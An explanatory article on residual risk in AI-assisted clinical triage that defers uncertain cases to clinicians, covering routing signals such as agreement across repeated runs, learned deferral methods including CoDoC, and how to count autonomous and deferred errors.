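# Residual risk in AI-assisted clinical triage with deferral to human review

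## What it means for a triage system to defer, and what risk remains

In AI-assisted clinical triage with deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to clinicians to decide. Developers have built or proposed such systems for breast screening, chest X-rays, bowel biopsies and diagnosis on admission to hospital. The residual risk is that patients can still be harmed, either because the AI was wrong about a case that nobody checked, or because a clinician got a case wrong or reached it too late.

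In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) used real hospital records to simulate admissions for complaints such as abdominal pain. Their AI agent, a large language model with access to clinical tools, starts from the patient's complaint, asks questions, requests an examination, blood tests and scans, and gives a diagnosis. Because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, the software runs the whole encounter five times and scores how closely the five diagnoses agree. This score is the routing signal, which the system can compute without knowing the right answer. If the score reaches the deferral threshold, set at 0.90 in the main simulation, the case enters the autonomous stream and no clinician reviews it. Otherwise it enters the deferred stream and a clinician decides. Coverage, the share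 of all cases in the autonomous stream, was 49.4%.

One of the simulated patients had early appendicitis with classic symptoms and a normal CT scan. The agent made the right diagnosis, but its agreement score dropped. A low enough score would send that patient to a clinician, who would have to repeat work the AI had already done correctly. In a second test, which used published case reports, the agent settled firmly on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, for a patient with high blood calcium. The true cause was an overactive parathyroid gland, but the case stayed in the autonomous stream because the agent's answers agreed with each other.

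### Three tasks called triage

People use "triage" for at least three different jobs, and a mistake costs the patient something different in each.

In an emergency department, triage usually means ranking patients by urgency. Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is rating them as more urgent. Radiology software does similar ranking when it moves suspected emergencies up the list of scans waiting for a reader. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. Somebody still reads every scan, so a ranking error causes a delay, which can itself harm a patient with a stroke or a bleed.

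Software that rules out disease, by contrast, looks for cases so clearly normal that no person needs to see them. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, study this for screening mammograms. A woman whose cancer the software misses gets a normal result, and perhaps nobody checks again until her next screening or first symptoms.

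For the abdominal patient above, triage had yet another meaning, a first diagnosis that decides where the patient goes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the job at first contact is often to spot the dangerous syndrome and avoid sending someone away unsafely, and that the final cause may emerge only after days of tests. In one of their cases, the benchmark counted the agent's diagnosis of a heart attack as an error because the reference answer was Takotsubo syndrome, a condition that mimics a heart attack. The physicians who reviewed such cases thought the agent's answer fitted standard early reasoning better than the reference answer did.

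Product descriptions often combine two jobs, separating normal from abnormal cases and prioritising urgent ones. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025) presents TRIA, a commercial product from Brazil, as a tool for both. A hospital considering such a tool should ask whether an X-ray the software classes as normal moves to the end of the reading queue or is removed from it.

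### Deferral, advice and queue ordering

Only if cases leave the pile does the system defer in the sense used here. Many clinical AI tools do something else.

Some triage systems advise on every case, and the clinician makes every final decision. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, describe two forms of this. In the sequential form, the clinician assesses the case before seeing the AI's output, while in the concurrent form the output is available from the start.

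Other tools only reorder the queue. In January 2020, the US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2020), created a regulatory category for them, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". Under the rule, as reproduced by Innolitics, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and standard care remains the default for all cases. A product can therefore be classified as triage software in the United States without being permitted to settle any case. The evidence required under the rule fits this limited role, and FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* lists improved time to review as an example of what a manufacturer might show.

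A system can also use more than one of these arrangements. Jia and colleagues propose three pathways: AI only, clinician only, and clinician and AI together. In their scheme, some deferred cases reach the clinician with the AI's answer and others without it.

A good result for an AI that advises clinicians does not show that the same AI is safe alone. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* pointed out that PRAIM, the large German study Vara cites as the foundation, tested radiologists reading with AI support, not autonomous triage.

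The idea of a program that declines to answer is decades older than these products. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, while *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow studied the trade-off between a program's accuracy and how often it rejects a case, and the framework that followed assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons to reject a case. It may be ambiguous, as with appendicitis and a normal scan, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Neither reason depends on who receives the rejected case. Research on "learning to defer", a name that dates from 2018, takes that person into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*,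 show that if all errors count equally, the ideal system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about that case. In symbols, where x is the case data, Y the true answer and M the expert's answer, the system defers when max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x), with the maximum taken over all possible answers y. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray and the radiologist has a 70% chance, deferring makes the expected result worse, even though the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong.

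### Why hospitals automate some cases and keep the rest

The usual argument for an autonomous stream is that there are too few people to read everything. Bernstein and colleagues cite one study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and another in which the billed work of more than 35,000 academic radiologists rose by 60% from 2008 to 2020. The number of doctors entering the specialty has not kept pace. Most of what radiologists read is normal. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of chest X-rays with any disease at 1% to 20%. In pathology, according to Jia and colleagues, large bowel biopsies make up 10% of all tissue requests, and 30–40% of those biopsies are normal.

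An AI that advises on every case saves clinicians little work, since they must still open each case and also check the AI's output. Removing normal cases does save work, but Jia and colleagues warn that the cases an AI can settle are likely to be the ones clinicians already handle fastest, so removing 40% of cases would save less than 40% of the hours.

The AI is wrong too often to handle every case alone. In the main simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it misdiagnosed 52 of 551 patients. Deferral sent 49 of those cases to human review and left the other three to the AI alone.

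Accuracy is also not the only reason to keep a person involved. Jia and colleagues work through the example of COBIx, an AI tool that classifies bowel biopsies, and in their proposed workflow a confident "normal" from the AI is not enough:

- The slide must be in focus and show enough tissue from the colon or rectum of an adult.
- The endoscopist must also have seen a normal bowel. If the endoscopy report describes something abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide.
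- A patient who has had a transplant may have graft-versus-host disease, which is too rare for COBIx to have learned, so a pathologist reads that slide too.
- Any abnormal result goes to a pathologist even when the AI is confident, because a mistake about cancer matters more than a mistake about mild inflammation.

This is a proposed design, and no trial has tested the full workflow. But the conditions seem sensible, and most of them concern information that a score computed from the slide alone would not contain.

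### Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and predictive value

Anyone judging a rule-out system will encounter four measures. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The AI makes the final decision on cases it classifies as clear and sends the rest to a clinician.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules out disease, nobody reviews | 5 | 760 | 765 |
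| AI sends the case to a clinician | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the AI flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears (760 of 950, or 80%). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are healthy (760 of 765, or 99.3%). Coverage is the share of all patients whom the AI clears (765 of 1,000, or 76.5%).

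The negative predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the AI:

NPV = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

If the same AI is used in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will clear 660 of every 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 660 will be ill. That is 1 in 33, compared with 1 in 153 before. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a predictive value from another site's study will hold locally.

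A high negative predictive value can also mislead when the disease is rare. Bernstein and colleagues ran an open-source model, Mirai, on 114,229 past mammograms with a cancer prevalence of 0.76%. At one threshold, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 75%. The model ruled out 85,220 mammograms, including 223 from women who had cancer, so the negative predictive value was about 99.7%. Ruling out every mammogram would have given 99.2%. The 223 cancers the model missed were about a quarter of all the cancers in the group, though radiologists in ordinary practice had also missed 82 of them.

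These measures apply only to yes-or-no questions. When the AI chooses a first diagnosis from a list, as in the abdominal case, researchers generally report accuracy, the share of cases in which it named the right condition.

### Residual risk in both streams

ISO 14971 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2019), the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk control is a measure that reduces risk or keeps it within a set level, and residual risk is the risk that remains after these controls are in place. The standard is written for manufacturers, who must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but others involved in a device's life cycle can also use the process.

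Under this definition, deferral is a risk control, but measuring risk requires both an error count and the harm each error is likely to do to the patient. The table above counts only errors, so five missed sprains and five missed strokes would look the same in it.

The table also omits what happens after a case reaches the clinician. Suppose the clinicians miss the disease in 4 of the 45 patients sent to them. The whole workflow has then missed 9 of 50, and a report that mentioned only the AI's 5 misses would leave out nearly half. Mozannar and Sontag likewise write the error of the combined system as the chance that the AI keeps a case and is wrong, plus the chance that it defers a case and the expert is wrong.

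That sum leaves out waiting, although their framework allows an extra penalty each time the system consults the expert. In a clinic, waiting can do serious harm. When the AI defers a case it would have got wrong, the patient is still harmed if the clinician makes the same mistake or corrects it too late. A case the AI would have got right can also end badly if the patient's appendix bursts before the review or the clinician overrules the AI's answer. The 190 healthy patients in the table also take up reviewers' time that the 45 ill ones need. The queue for human review belongs under the separate ISO 14971 clause on risks that arise from control measures.

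## How a case is sent to the AI alone or to a clinician

To route cases, the software first applies fixed exclusions, rules that send certain cases to a clinician whatever the AI's answer. It then computes the routing signal for each remaining case and compares it with the deferral threshold. A case enters the autonomous stream only if it passes both the exclusions and the threshold comparison.

### Fixed exclusions

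Exclusions come first because the routing signal can be high for a case that the AI should never have received. For example, a classifier built for bowel biopsies may confidently label a slide of stomach tissue, and its score may not show that the slide is the wrong type.

Some cases are excluded because of the input. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a safety plan for AI in radiology, recommends checking each scan before the model processes it. Software checks that the file is the right kind of scan, that its labels name the right body part, and that the resolution and use of contrast agent fall within set limits. It also measures noise and blurring from movement. If a scan fails a check, the software can alert a technician, who may be able to repeat the scan.

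Other exclusions concern the patient, such as the adults-only limit for COBIx, the bowel-biopsy tool. Jia and colleagues would also exclude the kinds of case that an AI often gets wrong. Their hypothetical example is spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that causes very little other change in bowel tissue. If COBIx turned out to miss it, the slide could go straight to a pathologist, but only if a doctor already suspected the infection. Jia and colleagues also cite a prostate cancer tool that struggled with variants such as foamy gland carcinoma. These are hard to exclude in advance because someone has to examine the slide to find the variant.

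A red flag is a symptom or finding, such as a sudden and extremely severe headache, so serious that a clinician must see the patient regardless of the score. Similarly, under the endoscopy rule for COBIx, an abnormal view of the bowel overrides a confident "normal" reading of the slide. Such rules can catch confident errors when they use information the AI did not have, but they depend on someone recording the finding where the software can read it.

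*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can recognise unfamiliar cases without a written list, using a classifier with four categories of skin lesion. The method separated lesions with other diagnoses from familiar ones only to a limited degree, so the written list still seems necessary.

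### Which answers the AI may settle alone

A hospital must also decide which of the AI's answers can stand without review. Developers have proposed three main layouts.

| Layout | The AI settles alone | A clinician decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confident negatives only | Cases with a confident "normal" | Everything else |
| Both ends of the scale | Confident negatives and confident positives | The uncertain middle band |
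| By type of case | Cases that meet conditions on task, context and seriousness as well as confidence | Everything else, with or without the AI's answer |

Vara's mammography software uses the confident-negatives layout. Jia and colleagues describe an earlier breast-screening design that adds a safeguard. Radiologists read the remaining mammograms without seeing the AI's answer, but a warning appears if they miss a lesion that the AI detected with high confidence. In a retrospective analysis, this design improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. Jia and colleagues object that automating only normal results can waste the AI's ability to find abnormalities that people overlook, and the warning recovers some of that benefit.

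Automating both negative and positive results requires two thresholds. Suppose an AI scores chest X-rays from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), and a hospital sets the thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9. The AI then clears an X-ray that scores 0.04, reports disease in one that scores 0.95, and sends one that scores 0.5 to a clinician. Whether it is sensible to automate positive results depends on what follows them. A false alarm means an unnecessary test if the next step is a tuberculosis test, but it could do much more harm if the patient goes straight to treatment. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions are too important to leave to the AI even when it is confident.

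The same objection applies to the agent that Zhang and colleagues built. Their routing rule uses only agreement between runs, so it would let the agent settle a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at the same level of agreement as a diagnosis of urinary infection.

In the layout that Jia and colleagues propose, which they call autonomous decision support, autonomy depends on the type of case. A team of clinicians and developers starts with the task. Image reading suits the approach better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly. The team then defines exactly which inputs, outputs and patients the tool covers, and considers five further factors together:

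- the clinical context, including the patient's history and other test results
- how critical the decision is
- the AI's confidence score
- the AI's known failures
- the known failures of clinicians, which may be a reason to show them the AI's answer

Under the proposal for COBIx, when the AI is confident that a slide is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the AI's answer, which is also used to sort the case by urgency. When the AI's confidence is low, the pathologist reads the slide and can ask for the AI's answer. Slides outside the tool's scope go to a pathologist without an AI answer. The AI alone still settles only confident negatives, so the practical difference from the first layout is the extra conditions, which the team must review whenever the developer updates the AI.

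The software should record why it deferred a case, because a blurred scan may need repeating, whereas a low score calls for a second opinion. Cardoso and colleagues want the reason linked to the patient's record and the case assigned automatically to an available radiologist with the right specialty.

### How Zhang and colleagues compared routing signals

None of these layouts is safe unless the routing signal tends to be higher when the AI is right. Zhang and colleagues tested several signals on the 551 cases in their main simulation, all from one Boston hospital. Each patient had one of seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or a urinary tract infection.

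One language model played the patient, working from the main complaint, a summary of the history and, where available, a list of medicines. The agent played the physician, had up to ten turns, and explained its diagnosis in writing. Test results came back as text, so the agent read radiology reports rather than the scans. The researchers ran each case five times on their own computers, using the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air.

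A separate language model graded the agent's diagnoses against the hospital's records. Physicians checked 181 of the cases, and their judgement matched the model's in 92.3% of them. In 4.4%, they accepted a diagnosis that differed from the record, so a few of the diagnoses counted as errors may be acceptable.

The researchers summarised each signal by its AUC, the area under a curve that shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers would pass at each possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen case the AI got right than for a randomly chosen case it got wrong, counting a tie as half. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AI got 499 cases right and 52 wrong, which makes 25,948 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.860 is equivalent to ordering about 22,300 of them correctly.

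| Signal | Computed from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across five runs | Diagnosis | 0.860 |
| Certainty of the wording | Explanation | 0.792 |
| Agreement across five runs | Explanation | 0.785 |
| Token probability | Diagnosis | 0.747 |
| Share of medical terms | Diagnosis | 0.674 |
| Share of medical terms | Explanation | 0.426 |

Agreement on the diagnosis was also the best diagnosis-based signal with three other language models. It was again the best on 990 harder cases from published reports, but its AUC was only 0.719. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how many errors would pass the threshold a hospital chooses.

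### The model's own probability

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its answer. An image classifier produces a raw score for each possible diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The largest probability becomes the routing signal. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier divides all its confidence among the diagnoses it was built to recognise, even if the patient has something else.

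A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Zhang and colleagues combined them as a geometric mean:

S = exp[(1/k) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, C)]

Here k is the number of tokens in the diagnosis, tᵢ is the i-th token, and C is the context the model has received. If a diagnosis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the score is the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90.

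This probability measures how predictable the wording was, and only partly whether the diagnosis is right. A familiar phrase can score highly even when it is the wrong diagnosis for the patient. In the simulation, some wrong diagnoses kept high probabilities, and errors were especially common where probability was high but the five runs disagreed. When agreement was high, accuracy was 99% to 100% whatever the probability, so probability helped mainly when agreement was lower.

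A probability score can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Shakir and colleagues developed their skin-lesion classifier mainly for dermoscopy images, which are taken with a special magnifying device, and then tested it on smartphone photographs from a source not used in development. Its macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight, fell from 74.27% to 54.92%. Calibration and coverage also deteriorated, although its AUC, which measures how well it tells the categories apart, held up comparatively well. A deferral threshold is a fixed number, so if the meaning of a 0.9 changes with the camera, the threshold no longer gives the protection it gave during testing.

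### Certainty expressed in words

Another signal comes from the language of the answer. Zhang and colleagues compiled a list of 35 hedging terms, such as "may", "suggest" and "possible", and computed

S = 1 − h/(k + 1)

where h is the number of hedges and k the number of words. An explanation of 99 words with three hedges scores 0.97. The method is cheap and easy to audit, and it worked better on the explanation than on the diagnosis, which is usually too short to contain a hedge.

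Its weakness is that it counts hedges without checking what they refer to. "This is appendicitis; pneumonia is unlikely" loses points for "unlikely", even though the writer has no doubt about the appendicitis. A model can also be wrong without hedging at all.

Technical vocabulary is an even poorer guide to whether the answer is right. The share of medical terms in the explanation had an AUC of 0.426, which is below chance, because wrong explanations tended to contain slightly more of them. The difference was not statistically significant and may reflect the kind of tests the agent ordered. Still, reviewers should not take an explanation full of medical terms as evidence that the answer is right.

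### Agreement across repeated runs

For the strongest signal, the researchers used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. They compared every pair of runs by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and took the average:

S = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

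N is the number of runs and eᵢ is the list for run i. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs give "appendicitis" and the fifth gives a diagnosis whose similarity to it is 0.5, six pairs score 1 and four score 0.5. The average is 0.80, so the case goes to a clinician under a threshold of 0.90. At this threshold, one run that differs from the other four is enough to defer a case if its similarity to them is below 0.75.

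The encoder compares phrases and does not directly measure clinical difference, so the score can fall when the same diagnosis is written in two ways and stay high when two different diagnoses have similar names. A hospital that changes the encoder, the language model or the number of runs must set the threshold again.

The more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake in all five runs. The mistaken diagnosis of multiple myeloma described earlier was one of several such cases. Physicians who reviewed them found that the agent had often given a familiar explanation without accounting for the evidence that would have ruled it out. Extra runs do not add an independent opinion, because they all come from the same model. Five runs also used about five times as many tokens as one, and running them one after another would take about five times as long.

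### Disagreement between models

Using different models might help with repeated mistakes. Cardoso and colleagues suggest giving the same input to several independent models built for the same task and checking whether their answers agree. For a yes-or-no question, the measure of agreement could be the share of models that give the majority answer. They don't measure how well the check works. It should catch errors that only one model makes, but models trained on similar data may well make the same errors.

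Zhang and colleagues tested a second model as an adviser, not as a routing signal. The physician agent could send its list of possible diagnoses to a medical language model for criticism before choosing one. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. This gives little reason to expect that adding a second model will help by itself, but it does not show whether disagreement between two models would identify the right cases to defer.

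### When the patient's history is missing

A routing signal is most useful if it falls when the AI has less information. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed the complaint and history from the instructions for the simulated patient, which had to make up its symptoms. The physician agent could still order the same tests, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. It missed 123 cases it had previously got right and correctly diagnosed 11 it had previously missed.

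Agreement across runs fell sharply along with accuracy. Token probability and the certainty of the wording changed much less. For pneumonia, both rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy fell. Under a fixed threshold, a system that used agreement would have deferred more cases as the information got worse, while one that used probability could have kept deciding many of them alone.

The AUC would not have revealed this difference. For agreement it was 0.875, slightly higher than before. The other signals also ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as they had with the full history, but their scores did not fall enough to reflect the greater risk. Tests of a routing signal should therefore check how its scores change when information is missing, as well as the AUC.

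However, the test may make agreement between runs look like a better sign of a correct diagnosis than it is. A simulated patient with no history can invent a different story in each run, which would lead to different diagnoses. A real patient who leaves something out is likely to leave it out every time. In one of the published cases, the patient had secretly taken a drug that caused the symptoms, and the agent consistently gave the wrong diagnosis, a form of temporary paralysis linked to an overactive thyroid.

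### Learned deferral

Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate whether a clinician would do better than the AI. The signals above estimate only whether the AI is right.

A straightforward method trains one model to diagnose and another to predict when the clinician will be right, then follows whichever has the higher confidence. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this can waste the AI's capacity. Suppose the clinician is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A simple model trained on all the patients may fit neither group well. It would be more useful if it learned the smaller group thoroughly and left the larger one to the clinician, but this requires training that takes the clinician's strengths into account.

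Their solution is to add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train a single model to choose among them. For each training case, the model receives the penalty

L = −log p(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

where y is the true diagnosis and p is the probability that the model gives to each option. If the expert was wrong, only the true diagnosis reduces the penalty. If the expert was right, giving more probability to "defer" reduces it too. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training leads to these values:

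p(diagnosis i) = P(Y = i | x) / [1 + P(M = Y | x)]

p(defer) = P(M = Y | x) / [1 + P(M = Y | x)]

For the blurred X-ray in the previous section, the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 70% chance. If there are only two possible diagnoses, the AI's diagnosis receives 0.80/1.70 = 0.47, the other diagnosis receives 0.20/1.70 = 0.12, and "defer" receives 0.70/1.70 = 0.41. The AI's diagnosis has the largest value, so the AI handles the case alone.

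In 200 simulated trials with two groups, a version of this method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the method that compares two confidences. On a standard set of photographs with simulated experts, the advantage was about one point. It grew when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.12% of the time, compared with 62.33% for the simpler method. These results support the reasoning, but the experts followed simple rules. Even the chest X-ray experiment used artificial experts, so it did not test whether the method can learn the less regular mistakes of real radiologists.

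Another of their experiments, on detecting offensive tweets, shows that routing can be unfair even when the expert is nearly fair. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the false-positive rates. The simulated expert had a gap of 0.03. When the simpler confidence method divided the tweets between them, the gap for the whole system was 0.449. A hospital should therefore compare error rates between patient groups for the complete workflow, because separate results for the AI and the clinicians could miss such an effect.

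### CoDoC

Researchers at Google tested a simpler kind of learned deferral on the recorded decisions of real clinicians. Their system, CoDoC, works with an existing AI without changing it. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). A few hundred cases are typically enough, and CoDoC does not need the images.

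CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each level of the AI's score. It then accepts the AI's answer where the AI is more accurate and defers to the clinician where the clinician is. In Dvijotham and Cemgil's example, the AI is more accurate at very low and very high scores, so cases with scores in between go to clinicians.

The researchers applied CoDoC to past mammograms from the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. Compared with this process, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis triage, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same false-negative rate, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

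The CoDoC analysis is retrospective. It uses readings that clinicians made in their ordinary work, and assumes they would have read the deferred cases just as well if the AI had removed all the easy ones. CoDoC also routes by score alone, so two patients who score 0.5 take the same route even if one has a condition that radiologists find easy and the other has one that they often miss. Mozannar and Sontag's method could in principle separate the two, because it also uses the image, but it would need far more data to learn how.

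### Developments since CoDoC

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a case in which a simple classifier and a simple routing rule could together make no errors. The existing learned deferral methods they tested, including Mozannar and Sontag's, failed to find a good pair. Under a standard assumption in computer science, the researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in general. They then offered an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate one for larger ones.

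The exact method lets a hospital include its limits as constraints in training. For example, if reviewers can handle only 30% of cases, the hospital can require P(defer) ≤ 0.30. It can also require the complete system to have equal error rates across patient groups.

Training data remain an obstacle because every case needs both a clinician's answer and a separate true answer. For a chest X-ray, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using one radiologist's reading as the clinician's answer and the consensus of at least three others as the true answer. Hospitals rarely need four readings of the same X-ray for ordinary care, so someone would have to pay for the extra readings.

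It is also unclear how much training a system to defer improves on using a good uncertainty score. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on data similar to the training set and on data that differed from it, and found uncertainty scores a promising basis for deferral. Uncertainty scores can also be computed without collecting clinicians' answers.

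*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a route in which the clinician sees guidance from the AI. The system sends each case to the AI alone, the clinician alone or the clinician with guidance, whichever is likely to do best. The paper describes itself as the first test of learned deferral on real medical data with human readings. CoDoC had already used clinicians' real readings, so the claim seems to depend on a narrower definition of learned deferral.

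Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is to get more information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a patient with a urinary tract infection had no urine test on record, and the agent's diagnosis varied from run to run. A urine test might have settled the diagnosis without a clinician's review. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives language models an explicit option to request missing evidence before they answer or hand over the case. Its experiments used synthetic patients and had no clinically validated standard for when to defer, so a deferral counted as the absence of a decision rather than as a correct decision.

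## Counting correct autonomous decisions, autonomous errors and deferred errors

To judge a routing rule, evaluators need a reference answer for every case, including the cases that went to a clinician. They also need to know what the AI would have answered in those cases. Each case then falls into one of four groups, depending on which stream it entered and whether the AI was right. Zhang and colleagues obtained these counts in their main simulation, at a deferral threshold of 0.90:

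| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous stream | 269 correct autonomous decisions | 3 autonomous errors | 272 |
| Deferred stream | 230 deferred correct cases | 49 deferred errors | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

- A correct autonomous decision is a case that took up no clinician's time. The count does not show that the patient would have received the right treatment, because each simulated encounter ended with the diagnosis.
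- An autonomous error is a wrong answer that no reviewer was due to see. It may or may not lead to harm, since a doctor on the ward might notice it the next morning. All three errors here also count the same, however serious the condition.
- A deferred error is a wrong answer that the routing rule kept from standing alone. Whether the patient then gets the right diagnosis depends on the clinician.
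- A deferred correct case costs a review that would not have changed the diagnosis. Some of these reviews are worth having anyway. Few surgeons would want to operate on the AI's word alone when a patient has classic symptoms of appendicitis and a normal scan.

Because the agent ran each case five times, the researchers had to settle on one verdict per case. This raised the model's accuracy from 88.4%, the average of single runs, to 90.6% (499 of 551). Comparing two products therefore requires knowing which kind of figure each developer is quoting.

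### Five rates from the same table

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 272 ÷ 551 | 49.4% |
| Error rate in the autonomous stream | 3 ÷ 272 | 1.1% |
| Autonomous errors per case seen | 3 ÷ 551 | 0.5% |
| Share of AI errors deferred | 49 ÷ 52 | 94% |
| Share of reviews spent on cases the AI had right | 230 ÷ 279 | 82% |

The two error rates are easy to confuse. The AI made a wrong diagnosis in 1.1% of the cases it settled alone. Those errors affected 0.5% of all patients, or about 5 in every 1,000 who arrive, and this is the rate a hospital needs to estimate how many of its patients will get a wrong diagnosis that nobody reviews. Both rates are imprecise because they rest on only three errors.

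Each of the five rates can mislead if a developer quotes it alone. The AI was right in 98.9% of the cases it decided autonomously but in only 90.6% of all cases, and it reached the higher figure by deferring half of them. A system that decided one easy case correctly and deferred the other 550 would have 100% accuracy on the cases it decided.

The number of autonomous errors per case seen has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how few cases the AI decides. Zhang and colleagues also tried routing by token probability. At a threshold of 0.98, the AI decided 22.5% of cases autonomously with 97.6% accuracy, or about 124 cases with three errors. Both rules produced autonomous errors in about 0.5% of all cases seen, although routing by agreement spared clinicians more than twice as many cases.

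The share of errors deferred should be compared with a baseline, because a system that defers every case defers 100% of its errors. If Zhang and colleagues had deferred 279 cases at random, they would have caught about 26 of the 52 errors. The value of the routing signal shows in the increase from about 50% to 94%.

Deferral can catch a high share of errors even when accuracy in the autonomous stream is poor. On the 990 harder cases from published reports, the best accuracy that routing by agreement achieved in the autonomous stream was 89.9%, at a coverage of 32.0%. About 317 cases were therefore decided without review, about 32 of them wrongly. Because the language model in that test was right only about 72% of the time overall, deferral still caught roughly 88% of its errors, compared with 94% in the main simulation. However, about one in ten of the unreviewed diagnoses was wrong, compared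 with about one in ninety in the main simulation.

The routing signal did almost as well as a perfect one would have with the same number of reviews, even though the 82% looks wasteful. The AI made only 52 errors in total, so any rule that deferred 279 cases would have sent at least 227 correct answers to review. The actual number was 230.

### Deferred errors and the patient's outcome

A deferred error is one that the system has intercepted but a clinician still has to correct, so the table does not show that the workflow failed only three of the 551 patients. No clinician reviewed the 279 deferred cases in the simulation. The researchers divided them into groups of 230 and 49 afterwards by comparing the AI's diagnoses with the reference diagnoses.

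If clinicians reached the wrong final diagnosis in just 4 of the 279 deferred cases, the reviewed cases would produce more wrong diagnoses than the unreviewed ones. Measuring how often review corrects deferred errors requires studies with real reviewers.

A hospital that runs such a system cannot fill in the whole table from its ordinary records. The software records which stream each case entered, and for deferred cases the clinician's decision provides at least a provisional check on whether the AI was right. Autonomous cases get no second opinion, so the hospital cannot tell the 3 errors from the 269 correct decisions until a patient comes back or someone checks a sample. A dashboard built from these records can therefore show coverage every day but not the autonomous error rate.

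### What counts as an error

All of these counts depend on the reference answers, which in this simulation came from hospital records. To check how reliable the records were, Zhang and colleagues organised a blinded review by physicians. Two physicians examined 111 cases, using the same clinical information that the agent could obtain. They made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis or the recorded one, then judged whether each of those two was clinically valid. A third physician settled disagreements. In a second round, six physicians reviewed another 70 cases, which the researchers had chosen to include more of the less common conditions.

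The physicians accepted both the AI's diagnosis and the one on record in 81.8% of the 181 cases. In another eight cases (4.4%), they accepted the AI's diagnosis although it differed from the record. In the remaining 25 cases, they accepted only the diagnosis on record, or neither.

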